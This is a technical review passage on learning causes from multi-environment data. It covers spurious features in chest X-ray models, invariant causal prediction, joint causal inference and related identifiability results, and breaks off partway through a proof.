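# Learning causes from data and the conditions that produced them: does it make models more robust in new situations?

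## What it means to learn from data and the conditions that produced them

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and each example was produced under particular conditions, such as the hospital or experiment it came from, the year, and the author. A dataset may or may not record these conditions. Researchers in statistics, causal inference and machine learning have long asked whether a learner that uses such a record finds causes more reliably and predicts better in situations unlike its training data. The answer matters because people often use a model in places that supplied none of its data.

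In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They then tested it on new X-rays from both hospitals and from a third source, the Indiana University network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.931 at the two training hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana.

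Much of the 0.931 had little to do with lungs. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and on 1.2% of the NIH images, and a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861. The network was in a position to use such a rule, because the hospital is visible in the picture. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two, partly thanks to the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the frame. Zech and colleagues also varied the difference in pneumonia rates on purpose. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. (Nobody can build the balanced set without knowing which hospital each image came from, so this is already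 a small use of the record.)

Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so every figure there is uncertain, including the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. A model can also do much worse at a new hospital and still be the best one available. The network trained on both hospitals did better at Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), though with so few cases that may be chance.

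Later studies disagree about the size of the loss. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on images from a Boston hospital. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.89 on other images from Boston, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, close to guessing, on images from Stanford. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, also trained on the Boston data and tested on Stanford and NIH images, but their models lost only 0.9 to 2.7 points on a scale of 100. Since both studies used Boston and Stanford data, the hospitals alone cannot explain why the losses differ so much. The studies differed in how they selected images and trained their networks, which presumably matters as much.

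The choice of measure also matters. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained networks on NIH images and found that they mostly kept their ability to rank patients at other hospitals, but that the cut-off for raising an alarm did not transfer. Averaged over the findings shared with NIH, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. At the cut-off tuned on NIH data, one network detected 42.4% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford.

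### The vocabulary

An *environment* is a set of examples produced under the same conditions, such as one hospital, one experiment or one period. *Context* is whatever information the learner receives, or can infer, about the environment an example came from. It may be the hospital's name or, as in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023), a batch of other inputs from the same environment. *Pooled training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), merges the environments and minimises the average error over all the examples without using environment labels.

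A *spurious feature* is an input that predicts the target in training but whose relation to the target changes with the environment, as with the metal marker. A *distribution shift* is a difference in distribution between the training data and the data the model is used on. *Covariate shift* is a mild form in which only the distribution of the inputs changes (the patients are older, say) and their relation to the target stays the same.

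Data from different conditions is often pooled before anyone trains a model. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier but throws away the information about which patterns hold from writer to writer.

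A *mechanism* is the rule that produces a variable from its direct causes and random noise. A *structural causal model* is a set of mechanisms, one per variable, and the arrows from cause to effect form its graph. An *intervention* is an outside change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the others unchanged. It need not be deliberate. For example, Müller's doctoral dissertation, *Robustness and Domain Generalization*, counts the difference between two image collections as an intervention if different cameras recorded them. Comparing environments relies on the assumption, stated in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), that a mechanism stays the same in every context unless an intervention targets it.

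### An example with two environments

Take three variables with these mechanisms:

- X1 is normal with mean 0 and variance v.
- Y = X1 + normal noise of variance 1.
- X2 = Y + normal noise of variance s.

The graph is X1 → Y → X2, and the task is to predict Y from X1 and X2. For example, Y could be the severity of a disease, X1 exposure to its cause, and X2 a laboratory reading that is precise in some hospitals and noisy in others. Environment A has v = 1 and s = 1, and environment B has v = 4 and s = 0.25. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same chain but also vary the noise in Y. Here that noise stays at 1, so the mechanism of Y is the same in both environments.

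The best prediction follows from a rule for combining two measurements. Given X1, the value of Y lies around X1 with variance 1. X2 is a separate reading of Y with error variance s. The best estimate weights each by the inverse of its variance, 1 for X1 and 1/s for X2, and scaling these to add up to 1 gives

weight on X1 = s/(1 + s), weight on X2 = 1/(1 + s).

In A the weights on (X1, X2) are (0.5, 0.5), and in B they are (0.2, 0.8). The mean squared error is s/(1 + s), which is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. A predictor that uses only X1 has a weight of 1 and an error of 1 in both environments.

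X2 is a spurious feature by the definition above because its relation to Y depends on s, which changes. The relation is not accidental, since Y causes X2, and X2 is very informative. The variance v does not appear in the weights, and a change in v alone would be covariate shift.

### Why one environment leaves several graphs possible

Suppose a learner has data from A only and wants to know whether X1 causes Y or Y causes X1. Under the true model, X1 has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. A model with the arrow reversed, in which Y is normal with variance 2 and X1 = 0.5Y + noise of variance 0.5, gives the same variances and covariance. These determine the joint distribution when the variables are normal with mean 0, so the two models fit equally well however much data the learner collects from A.

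Müller notes that data without further assumptions cannot separate three explanations of a dependence: X causes Y, Y causes X, or a common cause produces both. With more variables, the data can rule out some graphs. In the example, X1 and X2 are independent once Y is known, and three graphs imply this: X1 → Y → X2, the same chain reversed, and the fork in which Y causes both. The data rule out a graph in which X1 and X2 both cause Y, because it would make the two inputs uncorrelated, and they are correlated. The three remaining graphs form an equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. Methods for causal discovery typically estimate such a class, as Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) explain in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*.

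They also name the known exceptions, which are that non-normal noise, non-linear mechanisms or equal noise variances can each determine the direction. Environment A meets the last condition, since all its variances are 1. A learner that assumed equal variances would therefore get the arrows right from A alone, but that assumption is false in B.

A second environment helps to distinguish the two directions. In B, the reversed model fits only if Y has variance 5 and X1 equals 0.8Y plus noise of variance 0.8. So if Y causes X1, both mechanisms changed between A and B, whereas if X1 causes Y, only the variance of X1 changed and the rule Y = X1 + noise held in both. *Invariance* means that the relation between the chosen inputs and the target is the same in every environment, and here it favours the true direction. A graph or a set of causes is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data determines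 it uniquely under the stated assumptions. According to *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), the causes of a target are typically not identifiable without very many environments or extra assumptions of the kind just listed.

### Robust against which changes?

Finding the causes does not settle which predictor to use. Suppose the learner pools equal numbers of examples from A and B. Pooled training then arrives at weights of about (0.38, 0.62). Now add a new environment C in which the laboratory reading is poor, with s = 9. The mean squared errors are:

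| Predictor | A (s = 1) | B (s = 0.25) | C (s = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooled training on A and B | 0.53 | 0.24 | 3.56 |
| Best weights for each environment | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Whether X1 alone or the pooled predictor is more robust depends on the definition of robustness. *Worst-case robustness* looks at the largest error over a set of environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues want to minimize. X1 alone is more robust by that standard. *Average robustness* looks at the mean error over the environments, weighted by how often each occurs. If one case in ten comes from C and the rest come equally from A and B, the pooled predictor has an average error of 0.70 and X1 alone has an average error of 1. The pooled predictor has the lower average error until C supplies about a fifth of the cases.

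The worst case also depends on which environments are allowed. If s can grow without limit, any fixed positive weight on X2 leads to unlimited error, and using X1 alone is safest. If s never exceeds 1, the weights of environment A are safer, since their error never exceeds 0.5. Müller remarks that preparing for arbitrary changes is infeasible and pointless, because the distributions found in practice are usually related. A claim that causal predictors are robust is therefore incomplete unless it lists the changes allowed.

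New situations also differ in kind. Some are *new mixtures of familiar conditions*, such as a clinic where 30% of the cases resemble A and 70% resemble B. The mean squared error of any fixed predictor on a mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the parts, so the pooled predictor's error there is at most 0.53. Others are *conditions never seen*, for which no such bound exists. An environment with s = 0.5 lies between A and B and does little harm, while C lies far outside them.

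The difference is even greater for a learner that relies on context. The label "C" is useless to it if its training data came only from "A" and "B", so it needs to know s or estimate it. In this example, it can estimate s from the variance of X2 − X1, which is 1 + s and can be computed in C without any values of Y. But the estimate is right only if the noise in Y still has variance 1. Müller and colleagues warn that when test environments are very unlike the training ones, all methods have to extrapolate, with unknown chances of success and a greater risk of silent failure.

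### Five views and three claims

Researchers have proposed roughly five ways to handle the conditions that produced the data. The first is to use them to find causes. Invariant causal prediction, from Peters and colleagues, searches for inputs whose relation to the target never changes, while *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) treats the conditions as extra variables in the graph. The second is to remove their influence, as in invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, which seeks features for which the same predictor is optimal in every environment. The third is to condition on them, for instance by giving a classifier of magnetic resonance images the brand of the scanner, an example from Müller and colleagues. The fourth, from the AI safety organisation LawZero, is to record the source of every statement, so that most ordinary text would enter the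 training data as "someone claimed x" with author, venue and date. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm. The fifth is to ignore the conditions and pool the data. The best-known support for this is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which reports that carefully implemented pooled training reached state-of-the-art results on all seven of its datasets.

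Arguments between these views tend to run three claims together:

- Context helps to find causes.
- Predictors that use only causes, or that adapt to context, are more robust in theory: they have lower error over a stated set of possible environments.
- Such predictors are more robust in practice, when people train real models and test them under real new conditions.

None of the claims implies another. In the example, a learner may know for certain that X1 is the only cause of Y, but its predictor will still do worse than the pooled one in both A and B. A learner that knows s can have the lowest error in every environment without knowing which way the arrows point. Methods based on the theory can also fail in practice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a case in which IRM learns a predictor that does worse in unseen environments than the one from pooled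 training.

The X-ray studies are relevant mainly to the practical claim. Apart from the experiment with balanced pneumonia rates, they measure how much performance an ordinary model loses at a new hospital, so they don't show whether a model that used the record would have lost less.

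## The case for finding causes by comparing environments

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) offers a precise defence of the first of the three claims, that context helps to find causes. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016; preprint 2015) assumes that no environment acts on the mechanism of the target Y and that the noise in Y is independent of its direct causes. Under these assumptions, Y has the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same values of the direct causes, even if the environments differ widely in how the causes are distributed and in everything downstream of Y.

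If the relation between some inputs and Y changes across environments, those inputs cannot be the full set of Y's direct causes. To check this, a learner needs to know which examples come from the same environment, and it has to assume that no environment intervenes on Y. It doesn't need to draw a causal graph or know what makes the environments different.

The direct causes always have an invariant relation to Y, but other sets of inputs may have one too. ICP therefore keeps only the inputs that belong to every invariant set.

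### The procedure and its guarantee

For linear models the steps are:

1. Take every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, and test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass, meaning those for which the test finds no significant difference.
3. Return the inputs that belong to every subset kept.

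Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. One predicts the outcome in each environment using a regression fitted to the others, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every input ICP returns is a direct cause. This holds because the true set of causes is one of the subsets tested, and it passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection of all passing subsets cannot contain anything outside it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the results for the other subsets, so there is no need to correct for the number of subsets, even if there are thousands. At α = 0.05, ICP returns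 a false cause in at most one run in twenty. It may also return nothing, since an empty answer always satisfies the guarantee.

Peters and colleagues drew 100 random simulation settings and generated 1,000 datasets from each. ICP kept its rate of false discoveries at or below 5%, while every competing method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that relies on non-normal noise was best in 54.

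### Environments A and B again

In the example from the previous section, X1 → Y → X2, there are four subsets to test. The values for unlimited data are:

| Inputs | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.24 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |

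Only {X1} passes, so ICP returns X1. That subset has a larger error than the other one containing X1, but ICP selects for stability and ignores accuracy.

Now suppose only the laboratory reading differs between the environments, with v = 1 in both and s = 1 in one and 0.25 in the other. The variance of Y is 2 in both, so the empty set passes. {X1} also passes, and the two sets containing X2 fail. The empty set and {X1} share no variables, so ICP returns no causes. The comparison has ruled out X2 as a direct cause, but it gives no evidence that X1 is one.

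The result is different if only the exposure varies, so that v is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, while s is 1 in both. {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass, the latter with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in both environments. ICP returns X1 because the two sets share it, so in this example a change in the cause itself reveals the cause.

Peters and colleagues reach the same conclusion for linear models in general. Intervening on an effect of Y only rules out that variable as a cause, and intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others is useless. It is most informative to intervene on the "youngest" direct cause, the one that influences no other direct cause. If every other direct cause directly influences the youngest one, a single intervention there identifies all the direct causes for almost all values of the coefficients, even if the learner doesn't know which variable was intervened on.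 Their conditions for arbitrary graphs are stricter, such as a separate intervention on every variable except Y.

The environments need not come from experiments. Researchers can split an ordinary dataset by any variable that Y does not influence, as Peters and colleagues did with records of 4,739 American pupils. The target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. One environment contained pupils who lived closer to a four-year college than the median distance of 10 miles, and the other contained those who lived farther away. Of 8,192 subsets of the inputs, 1,565 passed the test. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero.

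In comments printed by the journal, several other statisticians were sceptical of this example. Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton noted that parents who value education may choose to live near a college, which would link distance to the outcome in ways the data do not record. Tyler VanderWeele found the effect of test scores "hardly surprising" and challenged the field to produce a result in social science that was neither trivial nor absurd. Peters and colleagues welcomed the challenge in their reply but did not offer such a result.

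### The yeast deletions

Genetics offers a better test because experimenters can delete the supposed cause and see what happens. Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary yeast as one environment and the deletion strains as another. When they looked for the causes of a gene's activity, they left out the strain lacking that gene, because the deletion affects its activity directly.

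To keep the test fair, they also removed the strain without gene G from the training data, together with a third of all the strains, before asking whether G affects other genes. They counted a predicted effect as confirmed if the target's activity in the removed strain fell in the top or bottom 1% of its distribution in ordinary yeast.

ICP predicted eight effects that could be checked against the data, and six were confirmed. Random guesses succeed 9.2% of the time by this criterion, so eight guesses would average less than one success. Two methods that estimate a causal graph each had two successes in their top eight predictions, and rankings by correlation had one or two. But eight predictions are very few for thousands of target genes. The success rate also depends on the settings. With a looser requirement on model fit, the same version of ICP made 21 predictions and got nine right,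 which is still far above chance.

In *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise on the same data with a stricter criterion. The activity of both genes had to fall outside the range seen in the other samples. About 0.1% of gene pairs meet this criterion. They ranked pairs by how often ICP selected them in random subsamples. The top four pairs all met the criterion, as did seven of the top 20, whereas 25 random pairs would contain 0.03 such pairs on average.

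Two things weaken this evidence a little. First, four of the seven successful pairs are neighbours or near neighbours on a chromosome, as their names show (YMR104C and YMR103C, for example), and removing a stretch of DNA may disturb the gene beside it, however active the deleted gene was. Second, both tests check only whether a deletion has some effect on the target, so they can't confirm ICP's stronger claim that the effect is direct.

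### Beyond linear models and known environments

Nothing in the argument requires linear mechanisms, but the test becomes harder without them. Heinze-Deml (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, compared several options. The one that held up across a wide range of simulations fits a flexible model to the pooled data and then tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. Applied to fertility rates, nonlinear ICP supported the earlier finding that child mortality is a central cause. (One can also treat the environment as a variable in its own right and ask whether Y is independent of it given the inputs, which leads to the graphs of the next section.)

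In a time series, the environments are stretches of time whose boundaries are often unknown. Estimating the change points first and then running ICP on the segments can invalidate ICP's guarantee. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) avoids this problem by placing a grid of possible change points over the series and testing for invariance across all the resulting segments at once, correcting for the number of tests.

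Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replace the pass-or-fail tests of earlier work with a probability for each set of inputs. They prove that the probability concentrates on the right set as data accumulate, and does so faster when the environments differ more. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) compares the quantiles of Y as well as the mean, on the grounds that the mean alone gives an incomplete picture of a causal relation.

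Researchers have also used ICP to check older methods. Some psychologists draw a "perturbation graph", with an arrow from one variable to another if an intervention on the first changed the second, and then delete arrows that a longer path seems to explain. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* proves that this procedure can give the wrong direct causes, and that the perturbation graph is a special case of ICP.

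### Hidden common causes

ICP in its basic form assumes that no unrecorded variable influences both the target and its causes. Suppose the example violates this assumption because a hidden variable H with variance 1 raises both exposure and severity, so that X1 = H + noise of variance v, and Y = X1 + H + noise of variance 1. The regression of Y on X1 then has a coefficient of 1.5 when v = 1 and 1.2 when v = 4, so {X1} now fails. If s differs as before, the other three subsets fail too, and ICP returns nothing even though X1 is a cause of Y.

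ICP can also return an indirect cause instead of a direct one. Suppose X0 → X1 → Y is a chain, X1 and Y have a hidden common cause, and the environments change only X0. Then {X0} and {X0, X1} both pass, so ICP returns X0, which affects Y only through X1. Peters and colleagues prove that every variable ICP returns is a direct or indirect cause of Y if the independences in the data reflect the graph and do not arise from effects that happen to cancel.

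They also propose a version that allows for hidden causes. It searches for coefficients such that Y minus the weighted inputs has the same distribution in every environment. In the example with H, a coefficient of 1 on X1 leaves H plus noise, with a variance of 2 in both environments, and no other coefficient on X1 gives equal variances. But ordinary regression does not find this coefficient, and a brute-force search takes a great deal of computation when there are many inputs.

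According to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), a later method, Causal Dantzig, avoids the search for linear models in which the interventions add something to the variables. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) points out that the method still needs the hidden cause to have the same distribution in every environment. That is hard to check because nobody has measured the hidden cause.

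Selection of the data is more dangerous, because it can make ICP identify a variable as a cause when it isn't one. Suppose a dataset contains only people admitted to hospital, and X and Y each make admission more likely. X and Y will then be related among the admitted even if neither affects the other, and the relation can be the same in every environment. Two groups of commentators raised this problem. Peters and colleagues replied that predictions of Y from X remain valid wherever the same selection and invariance hold, but conceded that predictions about intervening on X may be wrong.

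### Environments that act on the target

Suppose A and a new environment D both have v = 1 and s = 1, but the noise in Y has variance 1 in A and 4 in D. All four subsets fail, and ICP again returns nothing. When every subset fails, one of the assumptions is probably false. In the earlier example, ICP returned nothing because the empty set passed, meaning the data showed no need for any cause.

Niels Richard Hansen objected that a single environment in which something acted on the target can wipe out everything learned from the others. One remedy is to run ICP on each pair of environments and combine the discoveries, correcting for the number of tests. Pairs that include such an environment will generally yield nothing, but discoveries from the other pairs are kept.

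The remedy came up in a dispute over a dataset on 11 signalling proteins. Qingyuan Zhao and colleagues at Stanford ran ICP on the data and made three discoveries, only one of which matched a known interaction. The method used by the scientists who collected the data had reportedly recovered 15. The Stanford group suspected that the linear model was the problem. Peters and colleagues attributed the poor result to environments that acted on the targets, and reported that the pairwise version agreed reasonably well with the accepted network.

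### Low power and high cost

ICP is cautious by design, and with limited data it can return very few causes. A small sample lets wrong subsets pass, and each extra subset can only shrink the intersection. Strongly correlated inputs make this worse, as Wenliang Pan and Canhong Wen found in a small simulation, because one input can stand in for another. However, ICP tends to miss true causes rather than include false ones. A short list that is mostly right may be worth more than a long one to someone choosing which gene to delete next, but it is much less useful to someone who wants the full set of causes to build a predictor.

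The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues first used an ordinary predictive method to select ten candidate causes per target, then tested only subsets of up to three, which leaves 176. Such screening weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. The weaker guarantee holds only if the screening keeps all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, and any cause it drops becomes a hidden variable.

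Assuming more about the mechanism can also save time. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) consider targets that, apart from noise, depend on several yes-or-no conditions all being met. Their algorithm builds the rule one condition at a time and checks for invariance at each step, so the running time no longer doubles with each added input. Wu and colleagues use an approximation to handle many inputs, and report better accuracy and scaling than existing methods in simulations and on real data.

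### Will the invariance last?

Philip Dawid pointed out that an invariance found across the observed environments need not persist in a new kind of environment. Larger samples do not solve this problem. In the example, when only exposure varies, {X1, X2} has a perfectly stable relation to Y and predicts better than X1 alone. A learner that relied on that relation would do badly in environment C, where the laboratory reading is poor.

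Peters and colleagues answered with a stronger form of their theorem. If a set of inputs has an invariant relation to Y across a larger collection of environments that includes the observed ones, then with probability at least 1 − α, that set contains every input ICP returns. In the example, this protects the learner from naming X2. But the returned inputs may not be enough for stable prediction. If ICP finds only one of two causes, a predictor based on that one can still fail when the other changes.

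## The case for treating the conditions as variables in the causal graph

ICP searches for the causes of one target and assumes that no environment acts on that target. A learner can drop both restrictions by treating the environment as one more variable in the causal graph. It can then search for the whole graph at once, including any arrow from the environment to the target.

Joris Mooij, Sara Magliacane and Tom Claassen turn this idea into a general framework, Joint Causal Inference (JCI), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*. It has three steps:

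1. Add *context variables* to the data, which describe how each example arose, such as the country, the laboratory or the drug given.
2. Pool all the examples in one table, including the new columns.
3. Run a standard causal discovery algorithm on the table, together with any background knowledge about the context variables.

The original variables are called *system variables*. Unlike pooled training, JCI keeps the environment labels, as columns of the table.

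Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen give the example of a researcher who finds that pupils who play violent computer games for longer are more aggressive at school. The games may cause the aggression, or a hidden predisposition may cause both. If some countries banned the most violent games and only the predisposition caused the aggression, playing time would fall there but aggression would stay the same. If aggression also fell, and was unrelated to the ban among pupils who played for equally long, the games would be the better explanation.

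### How one context variable orients an arrow

In the running example, data from environment A alone could not show whether exposure (X1) causes severity (Y) or the reverse. Add a variable C that records whether an example came from A or B, and assume that neither exposure nor severity influences C. The possible graphs then imply different patterns:

| True graph | C and Y | C and Y, given X1 | C and X1, given Y |
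|---|---|---|---|
| C → X1 → Y | dependent | independent | dependent |
| C → Y → X1 | dependent | dependent | independent |
| C → X1 ← Y | independent | dependent | dependent |
| C → X1, and a hidden cause of both X1 and Y | independent | dependent | dependent |

The ICP tests showed that the distribution of Y differs between A and B, but the distribution of Y given X1 does not. C and Y are therefore dependent, but independent given X1, and only the first graph fits this pattern.

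Mooij and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that C and X1 are dependent, X1 and Y are dependent, C and Y are independent given X1, and X1 does not influence C. Then X1 causes Y, Y does not cause X1, and no hidden variable causes both. In the proof, the independence of C and Y given X1 rules out a direct link between them, so their connection must run through X1. Two arrows cannot meet at X1, because C and Y would then become dependent given X1. Since X1 does not influence C, the link between C and X1 has an arrowhead at X1, so the link between X1 and Y must point from X1 to Y. The result also assumes that the data are not a selected sample and that every independence reflects the graph, an assumption known as *faithfulness*.

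C doesn't have to cause X1, since the argument also works if a hidden variable influences both. But a correlation test would miss the dependence between C and X1, because exposure has a mean of 0 in both A and B and only its spread differs. A test that compares variances would find it.

### What the analyst has to know about the context

JCI always assumes that a single structural causal model produces both the context and the system. Analysts can add further assumptions where the case justifies them, most commonly that the system does not influence the context. This holds when the context is a person's age, or an experimental treatment chosen before any measurements. It may fail when a doctor examines patients before choosing their treatment. A stronger assumption is that context and system share no hidden common cause, as in a properly randomised trial. If both assumptions hold, the algorithm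 can usually skip learning the relations among the context variables, which saves time.

Even with random assignment, an algorithm can infer the wrong cause if the record omits part of the treatment. Mooij and colleagues describe an experimenter who flips a coin to decide which plants get sugar dissolved in water and which get nothing. The watered plants grow faster. If the record lists only the sugar, and the analyst rules out hidden common causes, the algorithm will infer that sugar makes plants grow. If the record also lists the water and the coin flip, it will infer only that at least one of the three affects growth, which is correct. The same problem can arise with laboratory data, because batches given different chemicals may also have been handled by different people or at different times of day.

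A label alone can also contain too little information. Suppose half of all patients take a drug for reasons unrelated to their health, and a trial then assigns the drug to half of its patients at random. The two datasets have the same distribution, so the label "trial" is independent of everything else. JCI therefore cannot orient the arrow between the drug and the outcome, although an analyst who knows that the trial randomised the drug can.

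Researchers using JCI don't need to know which variables a context acts on, since JCI can learn the arrows from the context like any others. It also allows hidden common causes and cycles, provided the discovery algorithm can handle them. Pooling data from different contexts can create a cycle even when no single context has one. For example, a car's engine drives the wheels uphill and the wheels drive the engine downhill, so a graph covering both situations needs arrows in both directions.

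### JCI on simulated and real data

Mooij and colleagues simulated linear systems with four system variables, usually two context variables, 500 samples per context and many hidden common causes. They then ran one search algorithm on different versions of the data. With observational data only, or with all the data pooled but no context variables, the algorithm detected causal relations not much better than chance. With context variables, its most confident predictions were almost all correct. The pooled runs used the same samples, so the improvement came from the context variables, which record where each sample came from.

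Adding the columns brought most of the improvement, even without assumptions about how context and system are related. Assuming that the system does not influence the context helped only slightly. Ruling out hidden common causes of context and system did not improve the inferred arrows between system variables, though it helped identify which variables each context acts on. Giving the algorithm those targets in advance was much more useful. Another method, which assumes that each intervention completely overrides the usual causes of a known variable, did best when that assumption was true and poorly when it was false.

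The most accurate algorithm becomes extremely slow at about seven variables. In simulations with 11 system variables and nine context variables, a faster algorithm also did better with the context variables than without them. A very simple search for the three-variable pattern described above was about as precise.

These simulations largely satisfied the framework's assumptions. Mooij and colleagues also tested it on real data, using the measurements of 11 signalling proteins that the Stanford group and Peters and colleagues had disagreed about. The data come from flow cytometry, which measures molecules in individual cells. The experimenters had divided human immune cells into batches and treated each batch with different chemicals. Mooij and colleagues analysed eight conditions, with 6,564 cells in total, without giving the algorithm each chemical's intended target protein.

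The algorithm oriented most of the arrows when it used context variables and all the optional assumptions. The graph resembled the network that biologists accept, although some arrows appeared reversed. Mooij and colleagues considered this a big improvement over the same algorithm without context variables. However, different algorithms within the framework gave considerably different graphs, and researchers dispute whether the accepted network is reliable or complete. So the protein data offer some support for recording the context, but we can't use them to determine how accurate the graph is.

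### Using time or place as the context

Researchers often don't know what differs between two environments. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes CD-NOD for such cases. The method needs only an index C, such as the time of measurement or the dataset number, which it adds to the graph as a stand-in for the unmeasured quantities that change.

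*Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA* (2019) lists the algorithm's first steps for two variables. The algorithm tests whether each variable depends on C, both on its own and given the other variable, and removes the variable's link to C if it finds independence. A variable that keeps its link to C has a mechanism that changes. The algorithm then removes the link between the two variables if they are independent given C.

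Leaving out C can create false links, because a change that affects two mechanisms makes the two variables look related. It can also destroy evidence about direction. Huang and colleagues give an example in which V2 = 0.3·V1 + noise in one dataset and V2 = 0.7·V1 + noise in another, with uniform distributions. Within each dataset, the error from regressing V2 on V1 is independent of V1. With non-normal noise, this happens only in the true direction, so either dataset alone is enough to identify V1 as the cause. If an analyst merges equal amounts of both, the fitted slope is 0.5 and the error includes an extra ±0.2·V1. The error then depends on V1, so this test can no longer identify the cause.

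To orient arrows, CD-NOD also uses a principle that goes beyond invariance. If no hidden variable affects both cause and effect, the distribution of the cause and the mechanism of the effect change independently of each other. In the wrong direction, the changes are usually linked. For example, take X1 → Y with four environments, in which the variance v of X1 and the variance w of the noise in Y are each either 1 or 4:

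| v | w | Variance of Y | Variance of X1 given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Every combination of v and w occurs, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. But in the reversed model, the variance of Y completely determines the variance of X1 given Y, which would be a strange coincidence if Y were the cause. ICP applied to all four environments would return no causes, because the noise in Y changes.

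This approach works for mechanisms of any form, including the linear model with normal noise, whose direction a learner cannot find in a single environment. But the learner needs several environments to judge whether changes are independent. If there are only two, and both parts of the model differ between them, the learner has only one change in each part to compare.

### A theorem for three environments

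Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that one base environment and two auxiliary ones can be enough to identify the entire graph, regardless of the number of variables and the shape of the nonlinear mechanisms. Earlier results of this kind either needed more environments as the number of variables grew or made strong assumptions such as normal noise. (All the variables in the graph must be measured. Causal variables that nobody observes directly raise a separate question about the number of environments.)

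The theorem doesn't add a context variable to the graph. It compares the distributions of the environments directly, under these assumptions:

- The graph has no cycles and no superfluous arrows.
- There are no hidden common causes, and the data are not a selected sample.
- The noise terms are independent of one another, and their joint density is positive everywhere.
- The functions that produce the variables are the same in every environment, and only the distributions of the noise terms differ.
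- The map from the noise terms to the observed variables is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- Faithfulness holds for the variables and for the ratios that appear in the proof.
- The environments differ enough. The slope of the log density must differ between the base and the second auxiliary environment for every variable, almost everywhere. For every variable that has effects, the slope differences for the two auxiliary environments must not stay in a fixed proportion as the noise varies.

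The two-variable case shows how the proof works. Let X1 equal its noise term S1, and let X2 be a function f of X1 and a second noise term S2.

1. In each environment, the log density of (X1, X2) is the log density of S1, plus the log density of S2, plus a term that depends only on f.
2. Subtract the log density in auxiliary environment e from the one in the base environment. The term for f is the same in both, so it cancels.
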